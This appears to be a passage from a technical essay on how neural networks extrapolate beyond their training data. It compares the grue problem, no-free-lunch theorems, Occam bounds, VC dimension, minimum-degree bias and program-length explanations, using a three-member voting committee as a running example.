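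The answer doesn't carry over to the committee, because its ballots are not a random sample of all eight kinds. If each kind were equally likely, 20 random ballots would miss both unseen kinds only 0.3 per cent of the time (own calculation). Jackson's test doesn't help either, because applying it to the committee means asking what would have happened if members 1 and 2 had both voted no, which is the question we started with. We can apply the test to emeralds because we know that looking at a stone doesn't change its colour.

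Solomonoff's preference for shorter programs favours "always green" in a language with words for green and blue, but "always grue" in a language with words for grue and bleen. The invariance theorem doesn't settle the matter, because an interpreter between the two languages only has to exchange two colours after t, and the two hypotheses differ only by that same exchange. Program length does help against grue-like predicates as a group, because there is one for every possible t and no language can have short names for all of them (own argument).

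In an earlier version of the same paper, Scorzato (2025) thinks this dependence on language rules out Kolmogorov complexity as a standard for choosing theories. More generally, he argues that anyone can combine all of a theory's assumptions into one symbol, Ξ, and state the theory as Ξ = 0, so that every theory has a single short assumption.

Scorzato's remedy is to tie simplicity to measurement. A direct measurement gives one connected range of values, such as 20 degrees plus or minus 1. Suppose we measure the colour of an emerald at about time t, with a small uncertainty about the time. The result is one connected range in terms of green and blue, but two separate ranges in terms of grue and bleen, because we can't tell whether we made the measurement before or after t. Long after t, nobody can tell whether a green emerald is grue without a record of when someone first examined it. Scorzato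 concludes that grue is a derived quantity, and that a theory stated in terms of it needs an extra step. He defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its shortest formulation, counting only formulations that are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision.

This separates green from grue, but it is less help in choosing between the two clerks' descriptions. Suppose each clerk gets 1 per cent of entries wrong, independently. The first clerk's record of member 3's vote is then wrong 1 per cent of the time, and working out from the record whether members 2 and 3 agreed gives the wrong answer 1.98 per cent of the time. For the second clerk, the two error rates are reversed (own calculation). The more precise quantity is therefore whichever one the clerk wrote down. Scorzato accepts that his measure depends on what people can measure. He also says that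 he wants to describe how scientists choose theories, and that a justification in terms of future success would be an attempt to solve Hume's problem. Even if he is right about simplicity, it doesn't follow that the next emerald is more likely to be green.

### What the input coding settles

A person can switch between green and grue at will, so it is hard to say which is simpler for that person. For a network, what counts as simplest is a factual matter. Its designers chose what each input stands for, and we can look up their choice in the code that prepares the data. Together with the activation function, the scale of the starting weights and the treatment of positions, that choice determines which interpolator the network tends toward. So if someone trained two networks of the kind covered by the theorem, one on each clerk's record and both with many irrelevant inputs, we should expect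 the first to let member 3 pass a motion alone and the second to apply majority rule (own prediction).

At most one of those networks would be right about (-1, -1, +1). The committee's actual rule determines which, if any, and that rule doesn't change with the record. So being simplest in a network's own coding isn't enough to make an answer correct.

Thorn and Schurz describe a case that shows the same gap in a person. Tamara can tell colours apart only through a sensor that detects grue. She samples some emeralds and finds that they are all grue. Then she learns that she examined them all before t, and works out that they are green. They use the case against Wolfgang Freitag's proposal, which forbids projecting a property if the evidence for it depends on knowing that the objects were examined before t. Under that proposal, Tamara would have to expect more grue emeralds, because she detected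 that the emeralds were grue and only inferred that they were green. Thorn and Schurz think, plausibly, that she should expect green ones.

A network trained on Tamara's sensor readings, with grue coded as +1, would predict grue if it followed minimum degree. Tamara can do better because she knows that an emerald's colour doesn't depend on when someone examines it. The six ballots don't give a network comparable knowledge about the committee, whichever clerk recorded them.

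## What could make one extrapolation correct

The correct output on (-1, -1, +1) depends on the committee's standing orders. The motion fails if they require a majority and passes if they let voter 3 pass a motion alone. In binary addition, the rules of arithmetic determine the answer. With +1 for the digit 1 and -1 for the digit 0, the digit carried into the next column is the majority of the two digits being added, x1 and x2, and the digit carried in, x3. If training never includes a column where x1 and x2 are both 0, the minimum-degree interpolator carries a 1 for 0 + 0 + 1, when the correct carry is 0 (own example).

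The six known rows are the same for addition and for a committee where voter 3 can pass a motion alone. No method that uses only those rows can be right about both, but someone who has only the rows might still have good reason to prefer one answer.

### If all four completions are equally likely

David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorems* from the 1990s seem to rule out any such grounds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them using bowls of oatmeal with three yes-or-no features. Someone has tasted six of the eight possible kinds, which leaves four ways to label the other two, just as with the ballots. If the four ways are equally likely, any predictor gets both labels right in one case, one label right in two cases and neither right in the last. On average it gets one of the two labels right, whether it uses majority, low degree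 or a coin toss.

This tie depends on measuring performance by the number of errors, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorems need not hold for other measures. With squared error and the four completions still assumed equally likely, answering 0 on both unseen ballots has an expected error of 1 per ballot, while any function with outputs of +1 and -1 has an expected error of 2. The minimum-degree interpolator outputs -3 on the unanimous no, which raises its expected error to 6 per ballot (own calculation), so -3 is a bad answer by this measure even if the ballots follow no pattern.

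The assumption of equal likelihood is much stronger than it looks. If all 256 functions of three votes are equally likely, the outputs for six of the eight possible ballots carry no information about the other two, and the first five carried none about the sixth. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that after a thousand years of blue skies, someone who held this assumption would think a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. The no-free-lunch theorems therefore show only that learning is impossible when past cases carry no information about new ones.

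The assumption does have one attraction, which is neutrality between descriptions. Any recoding of ballots or outcomes only rearranges the 256 functions, so equal probabilities stay equal. No other assignment of probabilities stays the same under every recoding, because any function can be turned into any other by recoding the output (own argument). Someone who insists on treating green and grue alike therefore has to accept that observing some emeralds gives no information about the rest.

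Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls the uniform assumption a tool for proving other results and doesn't defend it as a description of the world. His main result is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it is applied to. Knowing that the real distribution isn't uniform doesn't show which algorithm is better, because different non-uniform distributions favour different algorithms.

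In the 1990s he went further and argued that the uniform case is typical, since as many distributions favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this treats all distributions as equally likely, which needs as much justification as treating all functions as equally likely did. They also question what a probability distribution over learning problems would be. If it represents someone's beliefs, those beliefs need defending, and if it represents physical chance, there is little reason to think it exists.

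They keep a weaker claim, which needs no such distribution, that any method using only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. They add that many standard methods take both data and a model that somebody chose. One can then justify the method relative to the model by showing that it gets close to the best result the model allows. For a network, the input coding, architecture and starting weights serve as the model, even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

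Testing on held-out data doesn't get around this. *Cross-validation* sets aside part of the data and keeps the method that predicts that part best. Wolpert compares it with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst, and shows that without some assumption about the problems, neither has an advantage outside the training data. In the committee's case, neither procedure can separate the four interpolators, because any ballots set aside come from the six known kinds, which all four functions predict perfectly (own calculation).

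### What an Occam bound counts

Learning theory offers another possible ground, in guarantees that people often present as a proof of Occam's razor. They rest on the same kind of count as the guarantee for the shortest exact fit that Manoj and Srebro restate. If a learner considers C rules, the probability that at least one rule with an error above ε fits m independent ballots is at most

C(1 - ε)^m

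For all 256 functions of three votes, 1,000 ballots and an error of 1 per cent, this bound is about 1.1 per cent (own calculation). Here too the error is measured on the training distribution, so the guarantee covers all four interpolators equally. Wolpert warns that, however large the input space, a bound on error over all inputs doesn't become a bound on error outside the training data without an assumption about which problems are likely.

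Simplicity affects the calculation only through C, because there are few short descriptions. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, argues that the guarantee comes entirely from the small number of candidates. He imagines listing every rule in order and considering only those with serial number m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of data points n. There are about n/log n of these, so one that fits the data comes with a strong guarantee, even though most of them are enormously long programs.

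In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, Herrmann (2020) turns the same observation into a theorem. PAC ("probably approximately correct") is the kind of guarantee given above. An *Occam algorithm* returns a rule that fits the data and is not too much longer than the true one. Herrmann proves a parallel result for an "anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers the same number of rules, but the most complex ones. If the original theorem were a reason to favour simple rules, his would be a reason to favour complex ones.

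*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) replies that the two algorithms are not equivalent. Descriptions can be arbitrarily long, so there may be no most complex rules to choose. More importantly, the guarantee holds only if the candidates include the true rule or a close approximation. A search that starts with the shortest descriptions and works upward will eventually reach the true rule, whatever it is. Someone who searches only among rules with special serial numbers must already know that the true rule is among them.

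Shalizi sympathises with much of the reply but thinks that anti-Occam algorithms are well defined. He says that both they and Occam algorithms depend on the language of description. Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede that their objections to anti-Occam algorithms don't justify Occam's razor. They agree with Herrmann that the theorems give no reason to believe a simple rule because it is simple, but they defend preferring simple rules as a practical way to organise a search when little is known.

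This seems right, but the practical advantage does not extend beyond the training support. A search through formulas built from AND and OR stops at the rule about voter 3, and no ballot from the training distribution gives the learner a reason to go on to majority (own argument).

### Simplicity as a condition for guarantees

Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2025), defends a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. He measures the simplicity of a whole class of rules by its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. A class with a low VC dimension can therefore fit few patterns. Unlike the degree of a single function, VC dimension doesn't change when someone merely redescribes the inputs.

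Suppose we want the rule we choose to be nearly as good as the best one available, and its error on the training data to indicate its error on new data. For a single class of rules, we can guarantee both only if the VC dimension is finite, and the guarantees get stronger as the VC dimension falls. If we want to keep a very rich class, we can divide it into a sequence of simpler classes and choose the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for its class's complexity. This is a form of *regularization*, which means giving up some fit for simplicity.

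Dividing the rules into nested classes and favouring the early ones helps a lot if an early class contains a good rule, and does little harm otherwise. Sterkenburg uses an example with 100 nested classes, whose VC dimensions run from 1 to 100. If the best rule is in the 25th class, the error bound is a little over half of what it would be without the division. If the best rule is only in the last class, the bound is about 2 per cent worse (own calculation from his formulas). A high training error or a choice from a late class suggests that the sequence was a poor one.

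This is a better argument than the claim that simple rules are more likely to be true, but it can't settle the committee's case. The class of *linear separators* contains the rules that add up weighted votes and pass the motion if the total exceeds some threshold. It includes majority, which passes a motion when x1 + x2 + x3 is above 0, and the rule about voter 3, which passes a motion when x1 + x2 + 2x3 is above -1. It doesn't include the other two interpolators, which pass (+1, +1, -1) and (-1, -1, -1) but fail (+1, -1, -1) and (-1, +1, -1). Both pairs have the midpoint (0, 0, -1), so no weighted total can be above the threshold for both members of one pair and below it for both members of the other.

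A preference for linear separators therefore settles that a unanimous no fails, but it can't decide between the two remaining rules, which get the same penalty and disagree about (-1, -1, +1) (own calculation). The guarantees also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, as Sterkenburg acknowledges.

### Low degree as a belief about coefficients

The inductive prior behind minimum-degree bias can be stated exactly for random-feature models. Gradient descent from zero finds the output weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the data. We can rewrite that sum in terms of the polynomial. Let c be the coefficient of a product of k variables, and let v_k be the average square of that product's coefficient in a single random hidden unit. With very many hidden units, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given polynomial is

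sum over all products of c²/v_k

Cross terms between different products average to zero because the random starting weights are as likely to be negative as positive (own derivation). Abbe and colleagues show that v_k is of order d^(-k) for suitable activation functions, where d is the number of inputs. Each extra variable in a product therefore multiplies the penalty on a coefficient of a given size by about d.

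Now suppose that a statistician believes, before seeing any data, that the coefficients are independent and that each follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance v_k. The probability density of a polynomial is then proportional to

exp(-½ × sum of c²/v_k)

When the statistician sees exact data, she discards every polynomial that doesn't fit. The most probable remaining polynomial has the smallest sum, so it is the network's solution. Restricting a Gaussian distribution to the solutions of linear equations gives another Gaussian, whose peak is also its mean. The network's output on an unseen input is therefore her average prediction after seeing the data, known as the *posterior mean* (own derivation).

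The smallest example has a constant and one frozen bit:

f = c0 + c1x1

In training, x1 is always +1 and the output is always 1, as with the green emeralds, so the data show only that c0 + c1 = 1. With prior variances of exactly 1 for c0 and 1/d for c1, the leakage, which is the posterior mean of c1, is 1/(d + 1). The prediction at x1 = -1 is c0 - c1, with mean 1 - 2/(d + 1) and variance 4/(d + 1). The table gives the results for three values of d (own calculation).

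| Number of inputs, d | Leakage | Prediction at x1 = -1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1/16 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 1/151 | 0.987 | 0.16 |
| 1,500 | 1/1,501 | 0.999 | 0.05 |

Abbe and colleagues attribute the small leakage in their random-feature experiments to using only 15 inputs, which fits this pattern. The exact figures depend on the activation function because the theory determines only the order of v_k.

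The last column is hard to defend. With 1,500 inputs, the statistician is almost certain about what happens when x1 changes, although x1 never changed in the data. Almost all her confidence comes from the prior variance of 1/d, which keeps the combined variance of all the single-variable terms at 1. The data contribute little; with 15 inputs, they reduce the standard deviation of c1 only from 0.26 to 0.25. Each additional input reduces the effect she expects from each of the others. Adding 1,485 columns of weather readings to the 15-input file would make her about ten times as sure that x1 doesn't matter.

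For the committee, the same calculation uses variances of 1, 1/15, 1/15² and 1/15³ and only the eight terms in the three votes. It gives a prediction of 0.98 on (-1, -1, +1), with a standard deviation of 0.26, so majority's answer of -1 is almost eight standard deviations away. On the unanimous no, the prediction is -2.52 with the same standard deviation, so the statistician is also nearly certain that the committee's outcome won't be a legal vote. Including the terms with other inputs would increase the standard deviations here and in the table by a factor of at most 1.65 (own calculation).

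A network trained this way outputs only the mean, so its users never see a standard deviation. Reading the penalty as a Gaussian belief lets us ask whether anyone should hold that belief. It does not justify the network's answer, because any penalty made of weighted squares corresponds to some Gaussian belief.

### Should anyone hold this prior?

The most direct support comes from physics. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in 2017 that the functions describing the energy of physical systems are often polynomials of low degree, typically between 2 and 4. If low-degree functions are common in nature, a learner biased towards them is well aligned with nature in Wolpert's sense.

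This is a real reason to expect low degree in measurements of physical systems, but it doesn't carry over easily to votes or digits. It concerns quantities that physicists chose because the laws look simple in them, and even there the gravitational energy of two bodies varies as 1/r, which is not a polynomial in the distance r. People design voting rules and arithmetic for other purposes, and the carry digit has degree 3 because of how addition works. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick also stress that physical laws are symmetric. If voters are exchangeable and outputs must be legal, low degree leads to majority, so the physical argument as a whole arguably supports majority, which low degree alone rules out.

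A more general defence is that a learner that ignores features that never varied doesn't invent exceptions. Every dataset has countless constant features, such as the century it was collected in, and a learner whose predictions depended on all of them could predict nothing. Lattimore and Hutter prove a related result using Solomonoff's prior, which gives short programs more weight. Suppose the labels of all but a fixed number of inputs are known, and every known label is 1. As the input space grows, "always 1" keeps a fixed share of the probability, while the probability of any particular exception shrinks towards zero because a program has to specify where the exception is. Some algorithm therefore does better than chance on average, although they call the result "extremely weak".

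The proof holds only if the number of unseen inputs stays fixed. When one bit is frozen in training, half of the input space is unseen, so that number grows with the space, while the rule "the label depends on the first bit" keeps a short description. Lattimore and Hutter warn about this case with an example in which the inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings and the label is the first bit, but training covers only the eight strings that start with 0. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on every unseen string. They propose choosing the training inputs at random, which makes the simplest rule very likely to be the true one.

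It is still reasonable to ignore a constant feature when nothing is known about it. If 3 of 40 inputs matter and the constant one was determined at random, the probability that it matters is 7.5 per cent (own calculation). The argument is weaker when the feature stayed constant for a reason, for instance because people collected data only under conditions where the system was reliable. It hardly applies to the committee, where all three votes varied. Choosing the lowest-degree function there removes an interaction but gives voter 3 a power that no other voter has, which seems closer to adding an exception than avoiding one.

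Keinath-Esmail and Louis report a broader version of the defence for deep networks, which tend towards functions with short descriptions. Averaged over all Boolean functions, these networks do no better than chance, so their success must come from the kind of data people give them. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think the important question is why that data is so simple. An answer would support a preference for some kind of simplicity, but not necessarily for low degree, because the function with the lowest degree may not have the shortest description.

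The most serious objection to the prior is its excessive certainty. A defender can say that every belief definite enough to give predictions goes beyond the evidence, even the uniform assumption, which amounts to certainty that the known ballots are useless. But the preference for low degree doesn't require bell curves that narrow as the number of inputs grows. Someone who believed that each frozen variable had a one-in-ten chance of mattering a great deal, however many others there were, would still bet on ignoring x1, but with a one-in-ten doubt (own example). The objection is therefore to the Gaussian form and the shrinking variance, and a more cautious prior could give the same best guess.

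Illegal outputs are a smaller problem. We can take the sign of the output or restrict the choice to legal functions, as long as we decide which beforehand. An output of -3 can even be a useful warning that the network is extrapolating. But we get no such warning on (-1, -1, +1), the input where the minimum-degree interpolator differs from majority, because its output there is +1, which is legal.

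Critics also object that the lowest-degree solution can break a known symmetry of the task. The obvious reply is to consider only functions that have the symmetry and pick the one with the lowest degree. Low degree is then a fallback for when better knowledge is missing, rather than a general standard of correctness.

### Asking, reporting and abstaining

Often there is no need to choose between extrapolations, because one can ask the committee how it would decide (-1, -1, +1). If it would pass the motion, the minimum-degree interpolator does not change. If it would reject the motion, the new minimum-degree interpolator gives -5 on the unanimous no, which has the right sign for majority, and the best legal function is majority itself. So if majority is the rule, this one answer is enough for a preference for low degree to give the same decisions as majority on all eight ballots (own calculation).

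Asking about a ballot helps decide between the leading candidate rules only if they disagree on it. Majority and the rule about voter 3 both reject a motion that nobody supports, so asking about that ballot would not separate them.

If nobody can say which extrapolation is correct, a predictor can report how the interpolators disagree. Including every interpolator would show only that a ballot is unseen, because each unseen ballot passes under some of them and fails under others. The report therefore has to cover a smaller set, and choosing that set requires an inductive prior. For example, if the set is limited to linear separators, two interpolators remain, and the predictor would report "fails" for the unanimous no and "undecided" for (-1, -1, +1). This report is more informative than a single prediction, and it requires a weaker assumption than a full ranking of the interpolators.

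When someone has to act, the most probable outcome may not be the best prediction. Let p be the probability that the motion passes on (-1, -1, +1). Suppose that wrongly announcing a pass costs A and wrongly announcing a failure costs B. Announcing a pass has an expected cost of (1 - p)A and announcing a failure has one of pB, so announcing a pass is better when

p > A/(A + B)

The learner who started out giving equal probability to "the voters are exchangeable" and "any rule is possible" is now 94 per cent sure that the motion fails (p, the probability that it passes, is exactly 1/18). Suppose that the motion is to close a leaking gas valve, and that wrongly reporting a failure carries a loss of 20 while wrongly reporting a pass carries a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 1.11 for announcing a failure and 0.94 for announcing a pass. The learner should therefore announce a pass, even though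 it believes that the motion almost certainly failed (own calculation).

Unequal losses also break the tie in the no-free-lunch result. If all four completions are equally likely, p is 1/2, and announcing a failure has an expected loss of 10, compared with 0.5 for announcing a pass (own calculation). Lattimore and Hutter mention this kind of objection, crediting it to Carroll and Seppi, but set it aside and count all errors equally.

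*Abstaining*, or declining to predict, makes sense if it carries a smaller loss than the expected loss of the better announcement, which is 0.94 for the learner with the gas valve. An answer from the committee would be worth at most 0.94, because a reliable answer removes that entire expected loss.

The Gaussian prior's false certainty does practical harm when a statistician decides whether to check an answer. In the example with one frozen bit, the probability that the true output at x1 = -1 is negative is 4 per cent with 15 input variables and far less than one in a billion with 1,500. If either error carries a loss of 1, she should accept a loss of up to 0.04 to check the answer in the first case and practically none in the second (own calculation). She would stop checking because there were more variables, though she had seen no case with x1 = -1.

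## How to find out which extrapolation a network makes

A network's output on a ballot that never occurs in training is easy to observe but harder to explain. An output of +1 on (-1, -1, +1) could come from a stable bias toward low degree, from one particular random initialization, or from unfinished training.

### The test

The procedure that Abbe and colleagues use begins with a target function and a region to withhold. One trains the network on inputs outside that region until it fits them almost exactly. They required a training loss below 0.01. One then feeds it inputs from everywhere, including the withheld region, and calculates the coefficient of each product of variables:

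coefficient = average over all inputs of (product × network's output)

This works because two different products, multiplied together, average to zero over all inputs. With 15 variables there are 32,768 inputs, so a computer can check them all. With 40 there are about a trillion, so Abbe and colleagues used a random sample of 32,768. For a network near the committee's minimum-degree interpolator, a sample of that size gives each coefficient a standard error below 0.01 (own calculation).

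The last step is to compare the result with the target and with the minimum-degree interpolator. If the network has learned

(1 - α) × minimum-degree interpolator + α × target

then α is the leakage. It is 0 for a network exactly at the minimum-degree interpolator and 1 for a network that has recovered the target.

For the committee, let p be the network's output on (-1, -1, +1) and q its output on (-1, -1, -1). If the network fits the six known ballots, dividing its cubic coefficient by majority's gives a leakage of 1 - (p - q)/4 (own calculation).

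| p | q | Leakage | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | -3 | 0 | minimum-degree interpolator |
| +0.8 | -2.8 | 0.1 | mixture with 10 per cent majority |
| 0 | -2 | 0.5 | mixture in equal parts |
| +1 | -1 | 0.5 | yes if voter 3 votes yes, or if voters 1 and 2 both do |
| -1 | -1 | 1 | majority |

Two of these functions have a leakage of 0.5, but one gives no decision on (-1, -1, +1) and the other passes the motion. Leakage can't distinguish them because it is a single number and there are two free outputs, p and q. Every mixture of majority and the minimum-degree interpolator has p + q = -2, so it is worth checking this sum before interpreting the leakage.

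When a bit is frozen, some functions that fit the training data are not such mixtures, although Abbe and colleagues write as if all of them were. If the target is x1x2 and x1 is always +1 in training, then x2 + 1 - x1 also fits, but it is not a mixture of x2 and x1x2 (own example).

An average over repeated runs, such as Ma and colleagues' 60.11 per cent, may describe none of the individual networks. Listing the runs separately avoids this problem. Even ten runs with the same result show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 26 per cent of runs would turn out differently (own calculation).

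### Results with 15 inputs

In 2023, Abbe and colleagues ran their main tests with 15 inputs and ten runs per setting. They used the three targets from the earlier calculations: x0x1 - 1.25x1x2 + 1.5x2x0, the product x0x1 without the combination (-1, -1), and the sum of products of three neighbours around a circle.

An encoder-only Transformer and a random-feature model came close to the minimum-degree interpolator on all three. Products that a lower-degree expression could replace ended up with coefficients near zero.

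Two other architectures moved toward the minimum-degree interpolator but leaked, keeping a visible share of the higher-degree products. One was a *multilayer perceptron* with four hidden layers, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The other was a *mean-field network*, which has a single wide hidden layer and averages its units' outputs. On the committee's vote, too, these two leaked considerably more than the Transformer, while the random-feature model learned the minimum-degree interpolator.

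The perceptron also showed the effect on longer problems. Abbe and colleagues trained it on the product of all 15 variables, using only inputs with at most 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 entries of -1. The lower the limit, the smaller the coefficient of the full product and the larger the low-degree terms.

The random-feature models in the main tests used ReLU, the activation function for which the theory gives only a weaker bias. Their success is less surprising than it sounds, because those targets only required replacing products of two or three variables, where even ReLU favours lower degree. Abbe and colleagues tested the harder case with

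x0x1x2 + x0x3x4x5

where x0 is always +1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is x1x2 + x3x4x5. A random-feature model with the activation function (1 + z)⁶ learned it. The ReLU model replaced x0x1x2 with x1x2, but gave x3x4x5 and x0x3x4x5 equal coefficients. Those two terms cancel when x0 is -1 (own calculation), so the model has no opinion about half of the target and a wrong one about the other half. One leakage figure for the whole function would hide this.

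All these networks were small by the standards of 2026, and each learned a single function from scratch. The experiments, which took about 90 hours of GPU time in total, are good evidence about what gradient descent does with an untrained network, but they don't show how a large language model extrapolates after training on text. If someone described the six ballots to such a model and it answered by majority, the most likely reason would be that its training data included text about committees.

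### What changes the leakage

A higher learning rate increased the perceptron's leakage on x0x1, although it stayed below 0.5 at every rate that allowed stable training.

The size of the starting weights matters too, and for *linear networks*, which have no activation function, we can follow the reason step by step. Take the emerald example, where x1 and the output are both always 1 in training. Let the network compute

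b + u·v·x1

where b, u and v are adjustable weights. The term b stands for "always green" and the term with x1 for "always grue". Gradient descent changes b at a rate equal to the remaining error. It changes u at that rate times v, and v at that rate times u. If u and v start small, they barely move while b learns almost the whole constant, and by then little error remains for them to correct.

If b starts at 0 and u and v both start at s, very small training steps keep u and v equal to s·e^b. Training ends when b + s²e^(2b) = 1. The table gives the result for three values of s (own calculation).

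| Starting value of u and v | Leakage | Output at x1 = -1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | -0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.999 |

With the largest starting weights, the network predicts that later emeralds are blue. Abbe and colleagues prove that, for networks of this kind with any number of layers, the leakage vanishes as the starting weights shrink. They prove a similar result for two-layer fully connected linear networks, under a condition on the starting weights. They offer a conjecture for deeper ones, and a four-layer experiment supports it.

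When Abbe and colleagues increased the number of inputs from 15 to 40 for the target x0x1, the random-feature model leaked less, but the Transformer, the perceptron and the mean-field network leaked about as much as before. They expected this difference because networks such as the mean-field one can learn which inputs matter, whereas a random-feature model can't.

In some networks, the position of the frozen bit also matters. The main tests used *bidirectional attention*, where every position can draw on every other. Language models usually use *causal attention*, where a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues tried causal attention on 16 inputs, x0 to x15, with and without *positional embeddings*, the learned codes for each input's position in a Transformer. The target was a product of two variables, one of them frozen at +1. The table gives the mean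 leakage and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Target | Frozen bit | Without positional embeddings | With positional embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0x1 | x0 | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.02 |
| x0x1 | x1 | -0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
| x14x15 | x14 | 0.06 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| x14x15 | x15 | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| x2x8 | x2 | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| x2x8 | x8 | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.02 |
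| x7x13 | x7 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| x7x13 | x13 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |

Without positional embeddings, leakage reached 0.55 and 0.47 in two placements and was at most 0.15 in the other six. The small standard deviations show that individual runs in those two placements ended about halfway between the target and the minimum-degree interpolator. If each run had learned one or the other, the standard deviation would be about 0.5 (own calculation).

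In both exceptions, the frozen bit was the first or last of the 16. Without positional embeddings, a causal Transformer can infer position only from how much of the sequence each position can attend to, so the two ends may be the easiest to distinguish. This is a guess from two cases, and Abbe and colleagues leave the explanation open.

These two placements also show why accuracy is a poor substitute for leakage. In one placement, the correct output when x0 is -1 is -x1, and a network with a leakage of 0.55 outputs -0.10x1, which always has the right sign. In the other, a network with a leakage of 0.47 outputs 0.06x14, which always has the wrong sign (own calculation). Accuracy would be 100 per cent for the first network and 0 for the second, although both leakages are close to 0.5, where the output would be zero.

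### Predicting by program length

Minimum degree applies to functions with a fixed number of inputs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) instead makes predictions about programs that work for inputs of any length. The programs are written in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, which Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe the computations a Transformer can perform.

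A RASP program has no loops, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. A line of the program can apply an operation to each position separately, or it can imitate attention by having each position select the earlier positions that meet some condition and combine their values. Each line fits in one Transformer layer. RASP-L adds restrictions meant to exclude programs that a Transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. For example, a RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't divide a position number by two.

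Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a Transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. If that program also works on longer inputs, the Transformer should too. They present this as a way to predict behaviour and don't claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

Zhou and colleagues tested it on *decoder-only* Transformers, which use causal attention and produce a sequence one symbol at a time. Counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying a sequence without repeated symbols all have short RASP-L programs, and the networks extended all four to longer inputs. For instance, networks trained to copy up to 40 different symbols copied 50 without error. Zhou and colleagues could not write short programs for addition, parity or copying a sequence made of only two symbols, and the networks failed to extend these tasks to longer inputs.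 On addition and parity, the networks did no better than chance once the input was five symbols longer than in training.

More impressively, changing the format of a task had the predicted effect. For parity, Zhou and colleagues labelled the positions and had the network write down the running result after each 1, which makes a short program possible. Every run trained on inputs of up to 40 bits then solved inputs of 50 bits. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, they added intermediate steps that look helpful to a person but require a longer program, and performance on longer inputs got worse. The recursive reasoning that Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 is a similar intervention, since it also changes which rules have short descriptions.

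A weakness of the conjecture, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, is that there is no practical way to find the shortest program that fits a given training set. Saying that no short program exists therefore means only that nobody has written one, and a shorter program that nobody noticed could explain any failed prediction.

### A case where minimum degree fails

Zhou and colleagues also looked for a task where program length and polynomial degree give different answers. Their target is the logical AND of 20 bits, which is 1 only if all the bits are 1. Half of the training examples are all 1s. The others have a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits are always 1 in training. In the test, half of the examples are again all 1s, and the others have a single 0 among the last five bits.

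A two-layer decoder-only Transformer scored 100 per cent on this test. To find the score of the minimum-degree interpolator, code a bit of 1 as +1 and a bit of 0 as -1. The interpolator is then

(x1 + x2 + ... + x15 - 13) / 2

This equals 1 when the first 15 bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. It ignores the last five bits, so it outputs 1 on every test example and scores 50 per cent. All of its correct answers are on the sequence of 1s, which also occurs in training. It would get every new example wrong, whereas the Transformer got them all right (own calculation).

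The RASP-L program for AND is one line that searches everything read so far for a 0. A program that ignores the last five bits needs an extra condition. Zhou and colleagues add that perceptrons don't produce this result, so it reflects what is simple for a Transformer.

The experiment shows that this network did not extrapolate by minimum degree, but it doesn't establish that program length explains the extrapolation instead. A preference for symmetry makes the same prediction. If the order of the bits doesn't matter, every sequence with exactly one 0 must have the same label. The training data contain 15 such sequences, all labelled 0 (own argument).

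### Whether it is a boundary case

Abbe and colleagues replied in the 2024 version of their paper that such results seem to be "boundary cases". In the AND task, all 20 inputs affect the target, whereas their theory concerns functions that depend on only a few of many inputs. They support this with a test on the four-bit parity x0x1x2x3, where x0 is always +1 in training. When these four were the only inputs, their Transformer almost recovered the full product. As they added irrelevant inputs, the full product's coefficient fell rapidly and the network moved to x1x2x3, the minimum-degree interpolator.

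This is good evidence that irrelevant inputs can strengthen the bias, but it doesn't show that their absence explains the AND result. In the same experiments, the Transformer kept a strong minimum-degree bias on x0x1 without the combination (-1, -1), even with very few inputs, so having few irrelevant inputs is not enough to remove the bias.

The AND test also differs from the parity test in its Transformer and training task. Abbe and colleagues' Transformer reads the whole input at once and learns to output a number. The one in the AND test reads from left to right and learns to predict every symbol, including the input bits, so it also has to predict the five constant bits.

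The amount of training data differs even more. For x0x1 with 15 input variables, Abbe and colleagues trained on 24,576 of the 32,768 possible inputs. The AND task's training data contain 16 of 1,048,576 possible inputs (own calculation), and its test covers only five of the unseen inputs.

Causal attention alone seems an unlikely explanation. The Transformer in the AND test had positional embeddings, and Abbe and colleagues found a leakage of at most 0.17 with them. But they measured this on products of two variables, with settings otherwise unchanged from bidirectional training, so causal attention could still have an effect on AND.

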